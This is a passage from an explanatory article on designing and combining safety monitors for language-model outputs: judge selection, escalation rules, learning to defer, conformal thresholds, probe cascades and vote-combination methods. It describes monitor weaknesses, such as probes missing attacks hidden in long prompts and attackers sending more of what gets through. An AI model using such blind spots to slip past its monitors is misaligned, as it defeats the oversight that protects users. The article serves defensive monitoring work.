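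### When one judge or the full panel is better

On the other six tasks, the best plan was sometimes a single judge and sometimes all of them:

| Task | Single best judge | Selected plan (calls) | All judges, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, whether the reasoning is valid | 0.2350 | 0.2137 (2.9) | 0.1963 |
| MBPP, whether code passes hidden tests | 0.0226 | 0.0097 (1.7) | 0.0067 |
| RewardBench, preferred response | 0.0308 | 0.0291 (1.8) | 0.0201 |
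| Arena100K, preferred response | 0.2321 | 0.2321 (1.0) | 0.2286 |
| SummEval, quality of summaries | 0.0450 | 0.0450 (1.0) | 0.0446 |
| MATH-500, correct answer | 0.0731 | 0.0678 (1.7) | 0.0536 |

On Arena100K and SummEval, the procedure stopped after one judge, and six more calls per case would have barely reduced the risk. On RewardBench and MATH-500, combining all the judges cut the risk by 31% and 21%, respectively, compared with the plan the procedure selected. An operator with the budget for the extra calls should use the full panel on those two.

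Combining all the judges gave the lowest risk on all six tasks, as it did on JailbreakBench and LLMBar. The method's benefit is therefore fewer calls, and an operator should expect slightly lower accuracy in exchange.

Some tasks don't need a judge. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, unit tests settled whether the code was correct, and the procedure stopped there. A rule engine like Zanolini's could do the same for payments if a factual check fully answers the question.

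Simpler ways of choosing judges did about as well on benchmarks where there was little to route. A panel of similar size, chosen for the judges' individual accuracy or for low correlation between their outputs, had slightly lower risk than the selected plan on GSM8K, RewardBench and MATH-500. It had higher risk on JailbreakBench and LLMBar, but the routed plans also made more calls on those two benchmarks.

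### Adding duplicate judges

To test whether the method recognises copies, Zhu's team added four exact duplicates of the DeepSeek judge to the pools for JailbreakBench and LLMBar. The plans it selected did not change. For comparison, the team used a "reliability jury", which weights each judge's vote by its estimated reliability but counts every vote as separate evidence. The jury's risk rose from 0.138 to 0.159 on JailbreakBench and from 0.206 to 0.286 on LLMBar, because DeepSeek's opinion now counted five times. The number of calls it made rose from 7 to 11.

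Exact duplicates are the easiest case, since their gain is zero by definition. The team also tested near-duplicates on LLMBar, using ten judges built from five models with two prompt formats each. The routed plan reached 71.4% accuracy with 3.6 calls, while a regression on all ten judges reached 68.6%. A second prompt for the same model was sometimes useful as a specialist, so an operator should measure a variant's gain in each slice before dropping it.

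### How far to trust a learned route

The routes varied a lot between the ten splits. On LLMBar, the most common routes, such as sending natural pairs to Gemma, appeared in five or six splits. On JailbreakBench, no route appeared in more than four. The splits draw on the same labelled cases, so plans from new samples would probably differ more.

The plans also changed when the team built them from half as many labels. On average, only about a quarter of the calls that appeared in either version appeared in both. The risk hardly changed on LLMBar (0.1884 to 0.1904) or JailbreakBench (0.1094 to 0.1066), but it tripled on MBPP, from 0.0097 to 0.0306. On the first two, several judges may be nearly interchangeable in a given slice, so that it matters little which one the procedure picks. If so, a route is poor evidence that a particular judge is good at a particular kind of case.

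The routes are unstable because a change in one prediction can be enough to clear the threshold. JailbreakBench had 75 validation cases per split, so a gain of 0.005 means that squared error falls by a total of 0.375. Raising the predicted probability for a single harmful case from 0.3 to 0.7 achieves this if the other predictions stay the same. In a slice half that size, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough. With seven judges and two slices, there are 14 possible routes, and some will clear the threshold by luck.

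The more slices the cases are divided into, the more likely it is that some monitor will look best on a slice by chance. *Mining Robust Default Configurations for Resource-constrained AutoML* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which a program called ASKL 1.0 built a portfolio of machine-learning methods by considering one dataset at a time. Some methods matched a dataset well only by chance, and the portfolio did worse on new datasets than its builders had estimated.

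Zhu's team recommends keeping only the calls that appear in at least half of the splits, and collecting more labels before relying on the others. On LLMBar, that leaves two judges called on every case, plus three specialists. On JailbreakBench, it leaves one judge, Selene, and no specialists. The risk of 0.1094 is an average over ten different plans, and an operator following the team's rule would not use the routes that produced it. The JailbreakBench result therefore justifies collecting more labels and trying again, but not trusting any of those routes.

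A route also depends on the mix of cases in the labelled sample. On LLMBar, a plan built mostly from natural pairs worked poorly on a mostly adversarial batch. Dietrich, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, found the same problem in selectors for numerical optimisation programs. Their selectors closed the whole gap to the oracle on the problems they were trained on, but those trained on 24 random examples closed about 4% of it on new problems. Training on problems with the same mix as the test set worked better than training on a deliberately diverse set. Attackers partly control the mix of cases that monitors receive, because they can send more of whatever gets through.

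### Why a larger pool can hurt

Adding a monitor never lowers the oracle selector's accuracy, but it gives a real selector more to learn from the same labels. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, proved how this affects programs with an adjustable setting. Their selector picks from a portfolio of *k* settings, and both the portfolio and the selector come from *N* training problems. With performance on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between average performance in training and expected performance on new problems is at most about

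√((*d* + *k* log *t*) / *N*)

Here *d* measures how flexible the selector is, and *t* is the largest number of ranges of the setting, on any one problem, within which performance is constant. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. Balcan and colleagues also proved that the gap can be as large as about √((*d* + *k*) / *N*), so no better general guarantee is possible. Even a very simple selector can overfit badly if the portfolio is large. When *k* is the main term, doubling the portfolio means about twice as many training problems are needed for the same guarantee.

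The closest parallel in monitoring is the threshold at which a monitor flags a case. As the threshold rises, the verdict on a given case changes once, from "harmful" to "harmless", so *t* is 2. An operator who tunes a selector and a separate threshold for each of many monitors is in much the same situation as the one in the proof. An operator with fixed monitors has less to fit, but still needs labels to choose which ones to include.

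Balcan and colleagues also demonstrated the effect with CPLEX, a commercial program for optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. With 200,000 training problems, performance on new problems kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten settings, although it fell further behind training performance. With 1,000 training problems or fewer, performance on new problems eventually got worse as the portfolio grew to as many as 20 settings. An operator with a few hundred labelled cases is closer to the second situation.

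For judge panels, part of the problem is the number of verdict combinations. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations, nearly as many as the 149 cases available for building a plan on JailbreakBench. This helps explain why using the share for each combination of all seven verdicts did worse there than using the single best judge. In a companion study, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), Zhu's team measured how often a new case has a combination that none of the labelled cases have. On a safety task, the figure reached 21% with all seven judges. When the team used validation results to choose the number of judges, the panels averaged 4.5 judges on that task and between two and three on similar maths and code tasks.

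Routers for question-answering models also gain less from each additional model. Li and colleagues compared routers and found that even the oracle's accuracy levelled off as the pool grew, and that a small set of accurate models could beat a larger random one. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance generally improved when a pool grew from three models to five, but fell slightly when three weaker ones were added. One router's score on HumanEval dropped from 83.5 to 70.1 after that expansion, though other routers held steady or improved a little.

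The most accurate models may all fail on the same cases, so keeping only those isn't necessarily best. *FlexRouter* (2026) compared choosing models individually with choosing a set whose strengths complement each other. The individually chosen models were right slightly more often on average, but there were more questions that none of them could answer.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against ever dropping judges for low accuracy. A judge that is right on 30% of yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right on 70%, since an operator can reverse its verdicts. Li compared the five most accurate judges with full panels of 38 to 174, using labelled cases to correct the combined probabilities. The full panel had the lower cross-entropy loss on all four benchmarks, and adding judges greedily also did worse than keeping them all.

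However, the size of Li's effect is hard to believe. On one benchmark, the full panel's loss after the correction was 0.016, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. Before the correction, it picked the right answer only 74% of the time. Adjusting probabilities should not normally produce such a large improvement, so the result needs independent confirmation. Li's method also assumes that every judge runs on every case, which selection is supposed to avoid.

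The theoretical point still holds and agrees with Zhu's rule that exact gains are never negative. A weak monitor can be worth keeping if it adds information and the operator has enough labels to learn how to use it, but a copy of another monitor never is, however accurate. An operator should judge each monitor by its effect on the panel, as SATzilla's developers did when they dropped solvers that made the whole portfolio worse.

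### The steps in order

1. Collect labelled cases with the same mix as the traffic that the plan will face, and set half of them aside for the final test. If the sample includes extra harmful cases, weight the results back to the real rate of harm.
2. Run every candidate monitor once on every labelled case, and save the verdicts and the costs.
3. Declare a few slices that are recognisable before a specialist runs, each with enough harmful cases to measure a gain.
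4. Drop copies, meaning monitors that add no measurable gain overall or in any slice once a cheaper equivalent runs.
5. Add complements one at a time, starting with the largest gain after costs.
6. Route specialists to the slices where they clear the threshold. Repeat the selection on several random splits, and keep only the routes that recur in at least half of them.
7. Stop when no remaining monitor clears the threshold. Then compare the plan on the final test cases with the single best monitor and with all the monitors combined, counting misses and false alarms separately.

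## Passing uncertain cases to another monitor

Zhu's plans fix in advance which monitors run on which slice. An operator can also wait for the first verdicts on a case before deciding whether to escalate it. The operator then needs a rule for which cases justify a second review.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule, from 1970, is the standard rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives its general form, which is to decline whenever the expected loss from the best decision exceeds the loss from declining. For a monitor, declining means escalating the case.

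Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and a review costs 0.5 and always gives the right answer. Let *p* be the probability that the case is harmful, given the verdicts so far. The expected costs are:

- 10*p* for passing the case;
- 1 − *p* for flagging it;
- 0.5 for escalating it.

Letting the case through has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below 0.05, flagging it has the lowest if *p* is above 0.5, and escalating it has the lowest in between. In general, the lower threshold is the loss from a review divided by the loss from a miss. The upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a review to the loss from a false alarm. If the loss from a review were above about 0.91 here, the thresholds would cross and escalating would never be the best choice.

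In the running example, each combination of verdicts from A and B has its own probability of harm:

| Verdicts | Cases | Harmful | Probability of harm | Cheapest action | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 170 | 120 | 0.71 | Flag | 50 |
| Only A flags | 180 | 30 | 0.17 | Escalate | 90 |
| Only B flags | 140 | 40 | 0.29 | Escalate | 70 |
| Neither flags | 9,510 | 10 | 0.001 | Pass | 100 |

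The rule escalates exactly the 320 disagreements, for a total cost of 310. Without a reviewer, the cheapest policy is to flag a case whenever either monitor does, which costs 400. Following B alone costs 550.

Almost half of the remaining cost comes from the 60 errors that A and B share, which never reach the reviewer because the monitors agree on them. Sending them to review would raise the total cost, since the reviewer would have to read all 9,510 passed cases, at a cost of 4,755, to find 10 misses worth 100. A better reviewer would not catch those 10 misses, so an operator who wants to catch them needs a different monitor.

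The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would miss 7 of the 70 harmful cases among the disagreements and flag 25 of the 250 harmless ones. These errors would raise the cost by 95 to 405, eliminating the gain. The operator could recover a little by recalculating the thresholds, because escalation now makes sense only if *p* is between about 0.07 and 0.21. Escalating the cases that only A flags and flagging those that only B flags would reduce the cost to 385.

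This assumes that the operator knows *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. But small errors often do no harm, because the rule only requires knowing which side of a threshold *p* is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Passing cases that neither monitor flags would still be right even if their true probability were forty times the estimate.

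### Ranking cases for review

Operators often have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a known cost per review. They can then describe an escalation rule by two quantities, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines for classifiers in general. *Coverage* is the share of cases the monitor decides itself, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those cases, often its error rate. In the running example, coverage is 96.8% and selective risk is 0.62% (60 errors in 9,680 cases). A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at every level of coverage, so operators can see how selective risk would change if an extra reviewer let the monitor pass on more cases.

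Franc and colleagues proved that an operator can use the same kind of rule to minimize total cost, maximize coverage under a limit on risk, or minimize risk at a required coverage. The rule ranks cases by expected loss and escalates those above a threshold. Only the threshold and the treatment of ties depend on the goal. A monitor's scores are therefore good enough for escalation if they put the cases in the right order, even if the scores themselves are wrong.

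A monitor has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if its confidence is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

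Suppose a monitor gives 300 verdicts at three levels of confidence, and the operator recalibrates it by *temperature scaling*. This method divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, in this case 3:

| Stated confidence | After recalibration | Verdicts | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 100 | 85 |
| 95% | 73% | 100 | 60 |
| 90% | 68% | 100 | 77 |

Recalibration lowers the monitor's average confidence from 95% to 74%, which matches its accuracy. But an operator who can review 100 cases will still escalate the bottom row, even though it contains 23 errors and the middle row contains 40.

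*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. All the general-purpose models it tested were substantially overconfident. Temperature scaling made their calibration error 2.8 to 6 times smaller but did not change their risk-coverage curves. The value of escalation depended on how well each model's confidence ranked its errors below its correct decisions. When the models decided only the half of the cases they were most confident about, the error rate of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 24.7%.

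*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that temperature scaling can change the order of the cases when there are more than two possible verdicts. But fixing a bad order generally takes a method that can reorder scores, and several flexible recalibration methods that can do this made discrimination worse in practice.

Calibration matters if an operator takes the thresholds directly from Chow's formula, because a score of 0.05 then has to mean a 5% chance of harm. An operator who sets the thresholds by trying them on labelled cases can skip recalibration.

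### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every escalated case, but a second monitor will be better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to take this into account, which they call *learning to defer*. Their model either decides a case itself or passes it to a second decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge, who may have extra information and whom the designer can't retrain. The loss to minimize is the sum over all training cases of

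(1 − *s*) × the model's loss + *s* × the second decision-maker's loss

where *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides. Training adjusts both the model's verdicts and its choice of *s*. Passing on a difficult case lowers the loss only if the second decision-maker does better on it. If the second decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to the older one with a fixed cost of review.

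Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is uncertain about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing these, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Lee's team similarly found that the uncertainty of SafeRoute's small guard was a poor guide to which cases the large guard would correct.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best possible rule for deferring when all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty. The model should defer if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer. For example, a model that is 70% sure should keep a case that the expert would get right 60% of the time, but a model that is 90% sure should defer if the expert would be right 98% of the time.

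Counting errors directly makes training difficult, because the count jumps when a verdict changes. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a share, the shares add up to 1, and the loss on a case is

−log(share of the correct answer) − *e* × log(share of "defer")

where *e* is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 otherwise. When the expert was right, the model can lower its loss by giving a larger share to "defer". When the expert was wrong, any share given to "defer" is taken away from the correct answer or from other wrong ones, so it brings no reward. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss leads to the best possible rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. They also offer a version that gives less weight to the first term on cases the expert gets right, so that a small model can concentrate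 on the rest.

The test used small photographs and a simulated expert based on real people's labels. The expert alone was right on 95.2% of images, and the trained system on 96.3%. A simpler system, which estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately and followed the higher one, was right on 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. But the trained system sent 48% of the images to the expert, compared with about 21% for the simpler one.

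Their experiment on offensive tweets is closer to monitoring, and the two systems were almost equally accurate in it. With a simulated moderator who made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English, the trained system was right 92.9% of the time and the simpler one 92.4%. The classifier alone averaged 89.5%.

In the same experiment, escalation widened a gap in false alarms between groups of users. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated moderator with equal accuracy on both groups had a gap of 3 points. When the simpler system combined the two, the gap rose to 45 points, and the trained system did not do significantly better. An operator therefore has to check false alarms for each group on the whole pipeline, because figures for the separate monitors can be misleading.

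#### Several experts

An operator who can escalate to several monitors needs to estimate how likely each one is to be right on a given case. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the method to make this estimate for every expert. The best rule is then to defer to the expert most likely to be right, unless the model itself is at least as likely to be right.

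However, redundant experts cause problems in training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, analysed what happens when Mozannar and Sontag's loss has a term for every expert. A case that nine experts get right has ten times the weight of a case that none of them gets right, so easy cases dominate the training. Copies of an expert also make the shares smaller and closer together. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. With one expert, the ideal shares are 0.32 for the answer and 0.47 for the expert. With nine copies, they are 0.07 for the answer and 0.10 for each copy. The order is still correct, but the smaller difference is probably harder to learn from limited data.

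A proposed fix rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case. Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of all the other correct experts, so an early lead can grow and a rare specialist may never get cases. Their solution trains a separate yes-or-no prediction for each expert, which does not change the other experts' scores. On images of clothing, it did better than the loss with one term per expert in all 36 matched comparisons.

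### Setting thresholds that guarantee agreement

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade of language-model judges that, unlike these methods, guarantees a particular error rate. The judges choose the better of two responses, and the operator sets a target for how often their choices must match people's. The cheapest judge goes first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to the next judge. If no judge reaches its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

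To estimate confidence, Jung's team prompts each judge up to five times. Each prompt includes a few examples of one human annotator's preferences, so that the judge imitates that person. The team then averages the probability of each of the two possible answers across the runs and uses the higher average as the judge's confidence. Confidence is low when the imitated annotators disagree.

On the AlpacaEval dataset, the method reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095, compared with using the probability from a single run. Discrimination improved less, from an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people, because the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705 when the team gave the examples random preferences.

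The thresholds come from a sample of pairs that people have labelled, usually 500. For a single judge, the procedure is:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Among the pairs above the threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement that will hold with 90% probability.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last value before this upper limit exceeds the permitted rate.

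The third step makes the method cautious. Suppose the operator permits 10% disagreement. If a judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 accepted pairs, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If it disagrees on 8 of 100, the upper limit is about 13% and the threshold is rejected, even though the measured rate is below 10%.

Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method reached its target:

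| Dataset and target | Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, trusting its stated confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, threshold without the safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Summaries, 90% | Full cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, trusting its stated confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, threshold without the safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
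| Chatbot answers, 85% | Full cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade met its target about as often as the theory guarantees. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the pairs it judged. The pairs without a verdict were also harder for people, who agreed with each other less often on them (82% compared with 90%).

The savings depend on how many times each judge runs. With one run per judge and a target of 80%, the cascade judged 77.6% of the chatbot pairs for about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 on all of them. With five runs and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 run on every pair. One run per judge would have cost 0.66 times as much and judged 60.9% of the pairs, so the other four runs added very little benefit.

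#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers average agreement on the cases that receive a verdict. That suits response pairs, where either answer is about equally likely to be better, but it protects poorly when harm is rare. In the running example, a monitor that labels every case safe agrees with the correct labels 98% of the time, so it would meet a 95% target while missing every harmful case. The operator of a safety monitor needs a separate guarantee for missed harmful cases.

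The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But the test didn't include deliberate attempts to fool the judges, which safety monitors face from attackers.

### Limiting one type of error

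*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that controls false alarms and misses separately. While a model is writing, another model estimates after each step the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold. The alarm can stop the output or escalate it.

To set the threshold, the team uses *conformal risk control*. The operator collects *n* safe outputs and chooses the highest threshold for which

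(number of false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the permitted false-alarm rate

With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms. The added 1 allows for the chance that the sample was unusually easy. It also means that a limit of 0.05% would require at least 1,999 safe outputs, even if none of them caused an alarm.

This guarantee is weaker than Jung's. The false-alarm rate stays within the limit on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, but a particular sample could produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version whose guarantee holds with high probability, as Jung's does. It set a more cautious threshold and caught fewer bad outputs.

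Both versions kept false alarms within their limits in the team's experiments, but a limit on false alarms does not guarantee few misses. According to a summary of the work, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, the monitor with a false-alarm limit of 20% caught 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset but only 32% of harmful conversations on another. A more complicated monitor that analyses the whole history of scores caught 54% of those conversations, though it raised its alarms much later. The results probably differed between datasets because the scores for the first came from a model trained for exactly that task, while those for the second came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

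Like Jung's cascade, the method assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead uses conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run error rate without assuming anything about the distribution. But such techniques adjust to observed errors, and an operator seldom learns about a monitor's misses.

Guarantees are also hard to combine across stages. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for cascades do not, on their own, show how many errors each stage adds across all cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of the harmful cases they receive, and the second sees only what the first escalates. Together they miss 9.75%. The total could be higher if the second monitor's 5% was measured on ordinary cases, because escalated cases are usually harder. The operator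 should therefore calibrate the second monitor on cases that the first has escalated.

### Cascades that start with a probe

Activation probes take less compute than any other first stage for a cascade. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained simple probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, about as good as medium-sized language models, and the study recommends using probes as a first stage.

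The first stage can account for most of the computation in a two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic began with a single classifier that reads each response together with the prompt. They then put a classifier about a third as large in front of a newer version of it, and escalated around 10% of traffic. This reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, although improvements to the larger classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining computation because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe reduced the total by another factor of eight.

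| System | Computation | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single larger classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are much better established than the gain in security. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. With only one found, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per million, which is higher than the previous generation's rate. The final system also refused slightly more live requests than the two systems before it.

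The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second check and never blocks anything by itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. The system refused only about one in every 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Using the probe only to escalate fits Chow's rule, which puts the upper threshold close to 1 when the burden of a review is negligible compared with the harm of a wrongful refusal.

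Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both thresholds in their cascade, sending only the cases between them to a Gemini model. On their weighted measure, the error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either. Some cascades beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

Escalating more cases beyond the best point made the results worse, as the theory of learning to defer predicts, because Flash is wrong on some cases that the probe gets right. Cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than those with Flash at every level of cost. The cascade's reduction in cost is not in doubt, but its lead over Flash alone is uncertain, because the error bars are wide, most of them overlap, and the team chose the best points using the test data.

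The greatest danger in such a cascade is a first stage that is confidently wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, while Flash missed 6%. If the probe gives those attacks low scores, the cascade lets them through without calling Flash. The team found this weakness by testing long prompts separately, and their improved probe missed only 3%. An operator can look for other weaknesses by sending the second monitor a small random sample of the cases that the probe lets through.

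## Choosing between verdicts already given, or combining them

Escalation saves money because most cases never reach the second monitor. Once an operator has run every monitor on a case, there is no money left to save, and the operator only has to turn the verdicts into one decision. The operator can choose which monitor to believe on each case, or combine the verdicts with a fixed rule such as a majority vote.

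Choosing between yes-or-no verdicts is nearly the same as combining them. If monitor A flags a case and monitor B passes it, choosing a monitor means choosing whether to flag the case. The same is true of a larger panel, because any disagreement puts at least one monitor on each side. When all the monitors agree, the choice between them doesn't affect the verdict. A selector that receives every verdict is therefore a classifier for the disputed cases, and the oracle selector is a perfect classifier for them.

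A selector should therefore also be compared with rules that don't take the case itself as input. It may beat the single best monitor and still be useless, because one of those rules might beat that monitor by more.

### Fixed rules in the running example

Monitors A and B disagree on 320 cases. Using only their verdicts, an operator can follow A, follow B, pass every disputed case (flagging only when both monitors flag) or flag every disputed case (flagging when either does).

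| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 50 | 200 | 250 | 700 |
| Follow B | 40 | 150 | 190 | 550 |
| Flag only when both flag | 80 | 50 | 130 | 850 |
| Flag when either flags | 10 | 300 | 310 | 400 |
| Oracle selector | 10 | 50 | 60 | 150 |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best of these rules is to flag only when both monitors flag. When a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, flagging when either monitor flags is better. These rules close 46% and 38% of the headroom, respectively, without choosing between the monitors case by case.

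The selector with 151 errors in an earlier example would do very well by the standards of routers, but a rule that needs no training makes only 130. If both kinds of error count equally, passing all 320 disputed cases is right on 250 of them, or 78%, while B is right on 59%. A selector that is right on 70% would beat B comfortably, but training it would be wasted effort because passing every disputed case is right more often.

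### The likelihood-ratio rule

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 which rule makes the best use of evidence like this. For each combination of verdicts, the operator divides its share of the harmful cases by its share of the harmless ones. The result is the *likelihood ratio*:

| Verdicts | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60% | 0.51% | 118 |
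| Only B flags | 20% | 1.02% | 19.6 |
| Only A flags | 15% | 1.53% | 9.8 |
| Neither flags | 5% | 96.9% | 0.05 |

The operator then flags the combinations with the highest ratios, working down the list and stopping before the false alarms exceed the permitted limit. No other rule based on the same verdicts catches more harmful cases with as few false alarms. Under a limit of 2%, for example, the operator can flag the top two rows, which catches 80% of the harmful cases and flags 1.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the third row would catch 95% of the harmful cases but flag 3.1% of the harmless ones.

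An operator who knows the costs can calculate where to stop. The cheapest policy flags a combination when its ratio is above

(P(harmless) / P(harmful)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the running example, harmless cases are 49 times as common as harmful ones. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 49 and only the top row passes. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 4.9 and the top three rows pass. These are the two best rules from the previous table. Following B is best only if a miss is between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and following A is never best.

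The ratios don't depend on how common harm is. An operator can therefore measure them on a sample with extra harmful cases, as long as those resemble the harmful cases in real traffic, and adjust only the threshold. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (NeurIPS 2025) uses the likelihood-ratio rule to combine monitors when monitoring and intervening must both fit within a budget.

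### Learning to combine a larger panel

*k* monitors can produce 2ᵏ combinations of verdicts, so five monitors can produce 32 and ten can produce 1,024. A sample with 200 harmful cases has an average of about six per combination for five monitors, and fewer than one for ten. In practice, the cases cluster in the combinations where nearly all the monitors agree, which leaves even fewer for the disputes that a selector or combination rule is supposed to settle.

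Classifier researchers call the full table of combinations a *behavior knowledge space*. In *Static and Dynamic Selection of Ensemble of Classifiers*, Ko (2007) proposed replacing it with a table for each pair of classifiers. Seven yes-or-no monitors form 21 pairs with four combinations of verdicts each, and every pair can use all the labelled cases. Ko found that this works on some problems where the full table might not be usable, but that it improved only slightly on a simple majority vote ("a notch above," in Ko's words).

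#### Stacking

*Stacking* means training a second model to predict the correct label from the monitors' outputs. The simplest version, logistic regression, gives each monitor a weight, adds up the weights of those that flag the case and converts the total into a probability. For seven monitors, it needs eight numbers (one weight each and a constant) instead of 128. In Zhu's experiments, the logistic regression on all seven judges had the lowest risk on JailbreakBench.

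The drawback of this simplification is that each monitor's flag always counts the same, whatever the other monitors flag. This is far from accurate in the running example, where a flag from B multiplies the odds of harm by 380 when A passes the case but by only 12 when A has already flagged it, because the two monitors share so many false alarms. An operator can add a separate term for cases that both flag, but adding such terms for every group of monitors brings back all 2ᵏ combinations.

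Stacking also needs labelled cases from outside the monitors' training data. A classifier may have memorised its training examples, and a second model fitted on those same examples would then give the classifier's verdicts too much weight.

If the monitors report probabilities instead of bare verdicts, an operator can average the probabilities. According to VisionBib's annotated bibliography *Classifier Combination*, adding the classifiers' outputs did best in a 1998 comparison by Kittler and colleagues, even though the theory behind that rule makes the most restrictive assumptions.

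#### Dawid-Skene weighting

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates how reliable each monitor is without any correct labels. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the estimated rates to calculate each case's probability of harm, so that reliable monitors count for more.
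4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when they no longer change.

The method needs at least three monitors, because disagreements between two cannot show which one is wrong. It also assumes that the monitors' errors are independent given the true label. If several monitors share a blind spot, their agreement makes them look accurate, so the method gives them more weight and treats any monitor that disagrees with them as unreliable.

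Even exact error rates would not solve this problem. A flag from A has a likelihood ratio of about 37, and a flag from B has about 52. Multiplying them, as the independence assumption requires, gives about 1,900 when both flag, while the true figure is 118. The estimated probability of harm would then be 97.5% instead of 71%. The four combinations of verdicts stay in the same order, so a flag-or-pass decision might still be right. But an operator who used these probabilities to choose which cases to escalate could easily choose the wrong ones.

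### Following the monitor that is best nearby

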